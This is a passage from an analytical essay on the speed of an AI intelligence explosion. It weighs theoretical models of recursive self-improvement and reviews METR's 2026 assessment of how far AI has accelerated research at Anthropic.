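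They also hold fixed how well researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones, which matters for search. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power that one full-size experiment would use. AI that chose and interpreted small experiments better would raise this number. Each unit of computing power would then yield more, so research could speed up even if $\sigma$ were zero. The experiments on tuning and program search measured a related gain by counting how many trials each method needed.

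*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets aside limits on computing power and asks when AI labour can replace human labour. Greater efficiency lets the same computer do more AI research, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Thorstad's discussion of bottlenecks in algorithms shows why capability matters. If one-tenth of a process can't get faster, improving the rest can make the whole process at most ten times as fast. If that tenth is the work only people can do, halving it would raise the limit to 20 times.

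### How long one round takes

Even with enough computing power, an AI system needs time to build its successor. Ord calls the time for one full round of improvement the generation time. In the equation for $A$, improvement is continuous, so each small gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a laboratory may have to finish training a new model before that model can help build the next one.

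If each round takes at least six months, there are at most 20 rounds in ten years. Each adds a finite amount to $A$, so $A$ can't become infinite in that time, however large the gains are. Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, $A$ reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements add up without limit.

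If rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and $A$ becomes infinite even if every round adds only the same amount. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on also become arbitrarily short, but their total length has no limit, so $A$ stays finite at every date even if it grows enormously in each round. Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, and that a model with rounds usually produces this kind of growth.

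The first nuclear reactor shows how much generation time matters. Yudkowsky recounts that each neutron in it led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, with the same multiplication, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

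Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Rewriting an agent's scaffolding may take seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements first. If generation time has a minimum and each round improves $A$ by a fixed proportion, growth speeds up until it reaches a steady exponential rate, then later levels off as $A$ approaches another limit.

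A minimum time per round could take effect very late. In the case with $\varphi = 0.2$, suppose a round takes at least a month and can at most double $A$. The doubling time falls to one month after about 18 doublings, seven years in, when $A$ has grown about 250,000-fold. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Arguments from prediction

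Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks for a limit in prediction. An AI system that improves itself has to predict which changes will work, so if prediction is hard to improve, self-improvement will be too. Benthall models the system as a reasoner that starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis, and updates it as data come in. There are four ways to improve such a reasoner:

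- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data.
- It can get better data, which requires contact with the world.

Benthall concludes that changes to the algorithm alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. He also considers the case where the difficulty of further improvement rises in proportion to intelligence. Growth then approaches a straight line ($\varphi = -1$), so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

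The first two limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show how close present systems are to them. A system could far surpass human ability before it calculated perfectly or used its hardware as well as possible.

The third limit is the no-free-lunch argument in another form, and it holds only for a reasoner with no data. The laboratory has records of thousands of tests, and a successor can use earlier systems' conclusions about which kinds of change tend to work as its prior. The fourth limit is therefore the one that matters in practice. Most new data in AI research come from experiments, so Benthall's argument leads back to the dispute over computing power.

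### Arguments from complexity

The writer Ramez Naam argued that designing minds gets harder too quickly for self-improvement to run away. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes his argument and replies to it. Naam supposes that designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes $N^2$ units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much work, which is enough to design a mind with $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times the team's intelligence. That mind would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

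Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself instead of designing a successor from scratch, which would preserve 100% of its intelligence with little effort. A later post by Naam avoids this problem by considering how difficult each further improvement is. In that analysis, difficulty that grows faster than intelligence almost always prevents a runaway.

The growth equation shows what that conclusion assumes. Suppose an AI at level $A$ does research at a rate proportional to $A^q$, and the total work needed to reach level $A$ is proportional to $A^p$. Then

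$$\varphi = q - p$$

Naam's example has $q = 1$ and $p = 2$, so $\varphi$ is −1, as in Benthall's example. When $q$ is 1, any $p$ above 1 makes growth slow down. But if an AI twice as capable did five times as much research, $q$ would be about 2.3, and growth would accelerate even with $p = 2$.

A large $q$ is possible because small gains in judgement can greatly raise the hit rate. If only ideas at least three standard deviations above the mean are good enough, a blind searcher needs about 740 trials on average to find one. Raising the mean of the searcher's ideas by one standard deviation reduces that to about 44. This doesn't show that $q$ is large, because we don't know how much more capable an AI must be to produce such a shift. But Naam's argument also needs a value for $q$, and the difficulty of the design problem gives only $p$.

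Gwern also disputes how hard the design problem has to be. Naam compares it to the travelling-salesman problem, but the proofs that this problem is hard concern exact solutions in the worst case. Researchers have solved actual cases with up to 85,900 cities and found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible for one with 1,904,711 cities. Similarly, the laboratory only needs a better training algorithm than the one it has, not the best possible one.

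His other replies bear less on acceleration. He rightly notes that Naam holds computing resources fixed, while an AI could acquire more, but building data centres takes time and money. He also shows that small advantages can have large effects. The chess program Komodo would have won about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a reason to take a slightly superior machine seriously, but it isn't evidence that the machine could build a better successor more quickly.

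### Thorstad on sustained growth

Fast growth over a few doublings is much easier to defend than fast growth over many, and Thorstad thinks supporters of an intelligence explosion have argued only for fast growth over a few. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He points to a 1960 model of world population, which fitted past data well but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

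The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person produced a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this example comes from one early moment in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also denies that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was small.

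Thorstad also cites physical limits, such as the heat chips produce and the near-atomic size of transistors, and he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

This last argument depends on the scale. Ord explains that chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points a year improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. So results from games can't show whether progress is linear or exponential unless we know which scale matters. For takeoff speed, the relevant scale would be the amount of AI research a system can do, and none of Thorstad's five examples measures that. The sign of $\varphi$ can also change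 with the scale, so an estimate of $\varphi$ means little unless we know what $A$ measures.

Thorstad's argument is strong against confident predictions that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against a takeoff that ends after ten doublings, which would still be a thousandfold improvement. He accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent modest advances beyond current knowledge.

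### A simulated search

All these models use smooth curves, but a search can also progress in jumps. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by niplav, simulates an AI that searches for better versions of itself. Each point on a grid stands for an algorithm, and the point's height is the algorithm's power to search. At every step, the AI gains 0.1% more resources, moves to the highest neighbouring point if that is higher than its own, and then examines every point in a surrounding block and moves to the highest one. The block grows with the AI's intelligence, which is the height of its current point times its resources.

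Of 14 runs, each on a different landscape, nine had at least one sudden jump after the first step. In one run, a jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. A weak searcher gets stuck on a small hill because it can search only a small block. As its resources grow, the block expands until it includes a higher hill. The AI then jumps to that hill, which lets it search an even larger block.

However, the assumptions favour this result. In the code, doubling the AI's intelligence roughly quadruples the number of points it examines. The landscapes come from a method for drawing realistic mountains, so similar algorithms have similar heights and few are worthless, whereas niplav expects most real algorithms to be useless. niplav ran the simulation only once on each landscape and marks one of the 14 runs as probably invalid. niplav has since written that they no longer endorse the post much.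 The simulation shows how steady growth in resources could lead to sudden jumps, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

On a random landscape, climbing would again have no advantage, but the highest point in a larger block would still tend to be higher than in a smaller one, just as the best of 10,000 random ideas tends to beat the best of 100.

### Where a no-free-lunch limit would enter

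If the no-free-lunch theorem's assumptions held for AI research, the link in these models between an AI's ability and its hit rate would fail. All searchers that avoided repeats would need the same number of tests on average. Better AI could not shift the bell curve of ideas or learn more from small experiments.

The limit wouldn't affect the rest of the feedback, because the theorem concerns only the number of tests. Better AI could still choose tests more quickly and run more copies of itself, and more efficient algorithms could make each test use less compute. The model with $L = CA$ relies entirely on efficiency and doesn't include the hit rate, so $\varphi$ could be positive even if every searcher were equally good.

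The limit would matter most if computing power fixed the number of tests. More capable AI could then speed up research only by getting more from each test, which the theorem would rule out. The theorem therefore supports a slow takeoff only if research faces the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second specification and its problems have no regularity that a searcher could use.

Diminishing returns, by contrast, don't depend on the theorem. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and he argues that problems have this feature no matter who works on them. In the earlier case, with 1,000 improvements among a million possible changes, the theorem even implies constant returns if the improvements are equally valuable and don't affect one another. Any method that never repeats a test needs about 999 tests on average to find the first improvement, and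 about 999 more for each later one.

Now suppose the improvements differ in value and the laboratory has a perfect searcher, which always picks the most valuable remaining improvement. If the three best would cut training time by 30%, 10% and 3%, it finds them in that order in its first three tests. Its returns diminish from the second test onwards, while a blind searcher finds large and small improvements in random order.

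## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the increase. Both estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind them.

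A search experiment measures how well a system improves one program with one evaluator. A company's overall research pace is a more direct guide to takeoff speed because it also depends on staff, computing power and training time.

### How METR measured progress

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models,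 so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. This kind of index estimates both how capable each model is and how hard each test is, which puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests. METR's main result was that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

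| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| Same analysis, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 80. If the 20 newly solved tasks range from fairly hard to extremely hard, the successor is much more capable. If all 20 are about equally hard, a small gain in capability could be enough. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone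 do not rule out a very small acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress in those years. In the example, if the true earlier rate was 13.6 points a year instead of 10, 19 points a year is only 1.4 times as fast. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other developers' scores a poor comparison. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, suggests instead that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent ones.

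A single unusually good model can also raise the average pace for a year without changing the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the trend jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise didn't change. The newer unreleased models make that reading less plausible because their scores continue the faster trend. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in its technical document for Haiku 5.5.

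All these figures concern tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, when describing METR's report, that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Much of AI research is messy in this sense. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed the engineering but failed on judgement.

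### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. If a company's training compute grew fourfold every year both before and after October 2025, for example, that growth could explain steady progress but not a doubling of the pace. Forecasting AI Futures had suggested that unusually large compute might explain the jump at Mythos Preview, in which case progress might slow again. METR's finding makes that a less likely explanation for the whole year.

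Another possible cause is a new kind of model. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI capability, around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress even if people do the research that leads to it.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff have no agreed figure, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

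Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because coding each idea would take a day or two, and that with AI they try far more ideas. This increases the number of trials but may leave the hit rate unchanged. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out this kind of gain. If METR is right about the cause, AI already helps research considerably, but that could be true even if AI is no better than people at choosing what to test.

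Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR did. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

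Even if the answer of 12 is accurate, research as a whole may be only about twice as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which people work for five and wait for training runs for the other five. If they work 12 times as fast, their part takes about three days, but the whole project still takes about 5.4 weeks, which is 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if people worked faster still, the project could not be more than twice as fast, because the training runs would still take five weeks.

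METR's trials with software developers give another reason for caution. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) reports a later trial in which developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both of these later results are statistically compatible with no effect. However, METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

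*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises similar doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. Redwood wanted to know what Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent answering.

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers produce is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since Claude writes much of the code and more code is not necessarily better.

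Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless infers from the figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can produce. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The result depends on how much of research consists of coding. In one standard economic model, eight times as much code multiplies research output by

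$$8^{s}$$

where $s$ is coding's share of the work. If $s$ is one-third, output doubles, but if $s$ is one-tenth, it rises by only 23%.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that a conclusion depended on removed evidence, but not what that evidence was. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to combine it into an overall assessment, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

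Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, although "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

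METR took no payment for the assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could still influence the result through the data it supplied. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics.

Anthropic also had a financial interest in how the public saw its progress. When METR's report appeared, the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes as potentially the biggest offering ever. Fast progress might attract investors but also bring demands for regulation, so it isn't obvious which way this interest would bias the figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,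 had called in September for AI companies to slow down. An independent finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace was awkward for him, though it also supported his warning.

### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public risk report of August, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at that time.

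The August and November assessments differ partly because of timing. Anthropic was describing the models it had in mid-July, whereas METR included models that finished training as late as October. In September, the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

Anthropic's factor of two also refers only to the speedup from AI, whereas METR's covers the whole acceleration, whatever its cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI has not doubled its pace even if METR is right that the pace has doubled.

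The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading the November report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company appears to have crossed the threshold, which she calls "dramatic acceleration".

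In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) argued that a survey of staff provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The November assessment describes this situation, as staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

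### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures need an independent check.

A rise in the share of work that Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much faster research is going. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up research at all, if a person would have done that quarter just as quickly. But if the steps follow one another and Claude finishes the slowest quarter of them almost instantly, the whole takes at least a quarter less time.

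The share is also hard to extrapolate. Based on Anthropic's internal data, Benjamin Todd (quoted by thezvi) expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. But a straight line through the February and August figures passes 50% in about February 2027, and an S-shaped curve through them passes it as early as October 2026. Neither curve accounts for the fact that the remaining tasks may be harder to automate than the first quarter of tasks.

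In September, OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like Anthropic's index, OpenAI's claim is a company's judgement of its own product, and its definition of an intern covers only research that someone has already turned into a clear task.

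### Will the pace keep rising?

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. It sees a significant risk that AI will speed up research even more. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, so it isn't confident in this assessment.

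The report surprised several people who follow the subject. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford emphasised that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. Forecasts based on public models could therefore have missed it.

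thezvi was less surprised and changed his own forecast only slightly. He writes that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. A naive extrapolation, in his words, puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. By this he means AI that develops its successors without people. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still run into bottlenecks.

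A doubled rate isn't enough to support that extrapolation, because METR compared only two periods, and two rates can't show whether the pace is still rising. If Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the following year, the next year could bring another 19 points or 36. A one-off increase in $k$ in the growth equation could produce the same doubling as a positive $\varphi$.

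METR does have some evidence of a continuing rise, because some growth rates seem to have increased again recently. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, lists this among the reasons METR may have underestimated the acceleration. The reasons METR may have overestimated it include causes other than AI, the focus on tasks that are easy to check, and an unusually slow start by Anthropic between 2023 and 2025.

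Ramez Naam, who had argued that the difficulty of designing minds rises too quickly for a runaway, remained sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He read the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. This doesn't contradict METR, which studied a different company and relied mainly on benchmarks. But if AI gets much better at benchmarks without getting better at research, faster progress on benchmarks will not speed up research further.

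A feedback loop can also double the pace without being strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose every 1% improvement in AI helps researchers to find a further 0.5%, which helps them to find another 0.25%, and so on. The total is

$$1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$$

so the loop doubles whatever progress people and growing computing power would have produced anyway. If those sources of progress stopped, the loop would die out too. At a strength of 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would multiply progress by ten, and at 1 or above the sum would have no limit.

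Cunningham and colleagues' estimates put the loop below that limit, since each extra point on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by about 9%, less than the 15% needed to reach it. If the loop's strength is proportional to this figure, it is at most about 0.6, which would eventually multiply progress by up to 2.5. Their estimate is as uncertain as METR's, but the two are consistent, and neither implies that growth has become self-sustaining. However, the 9% figure was rising, and near the limit a small increase has a large effect. At 12%, the loop would multiply progress by up to five.
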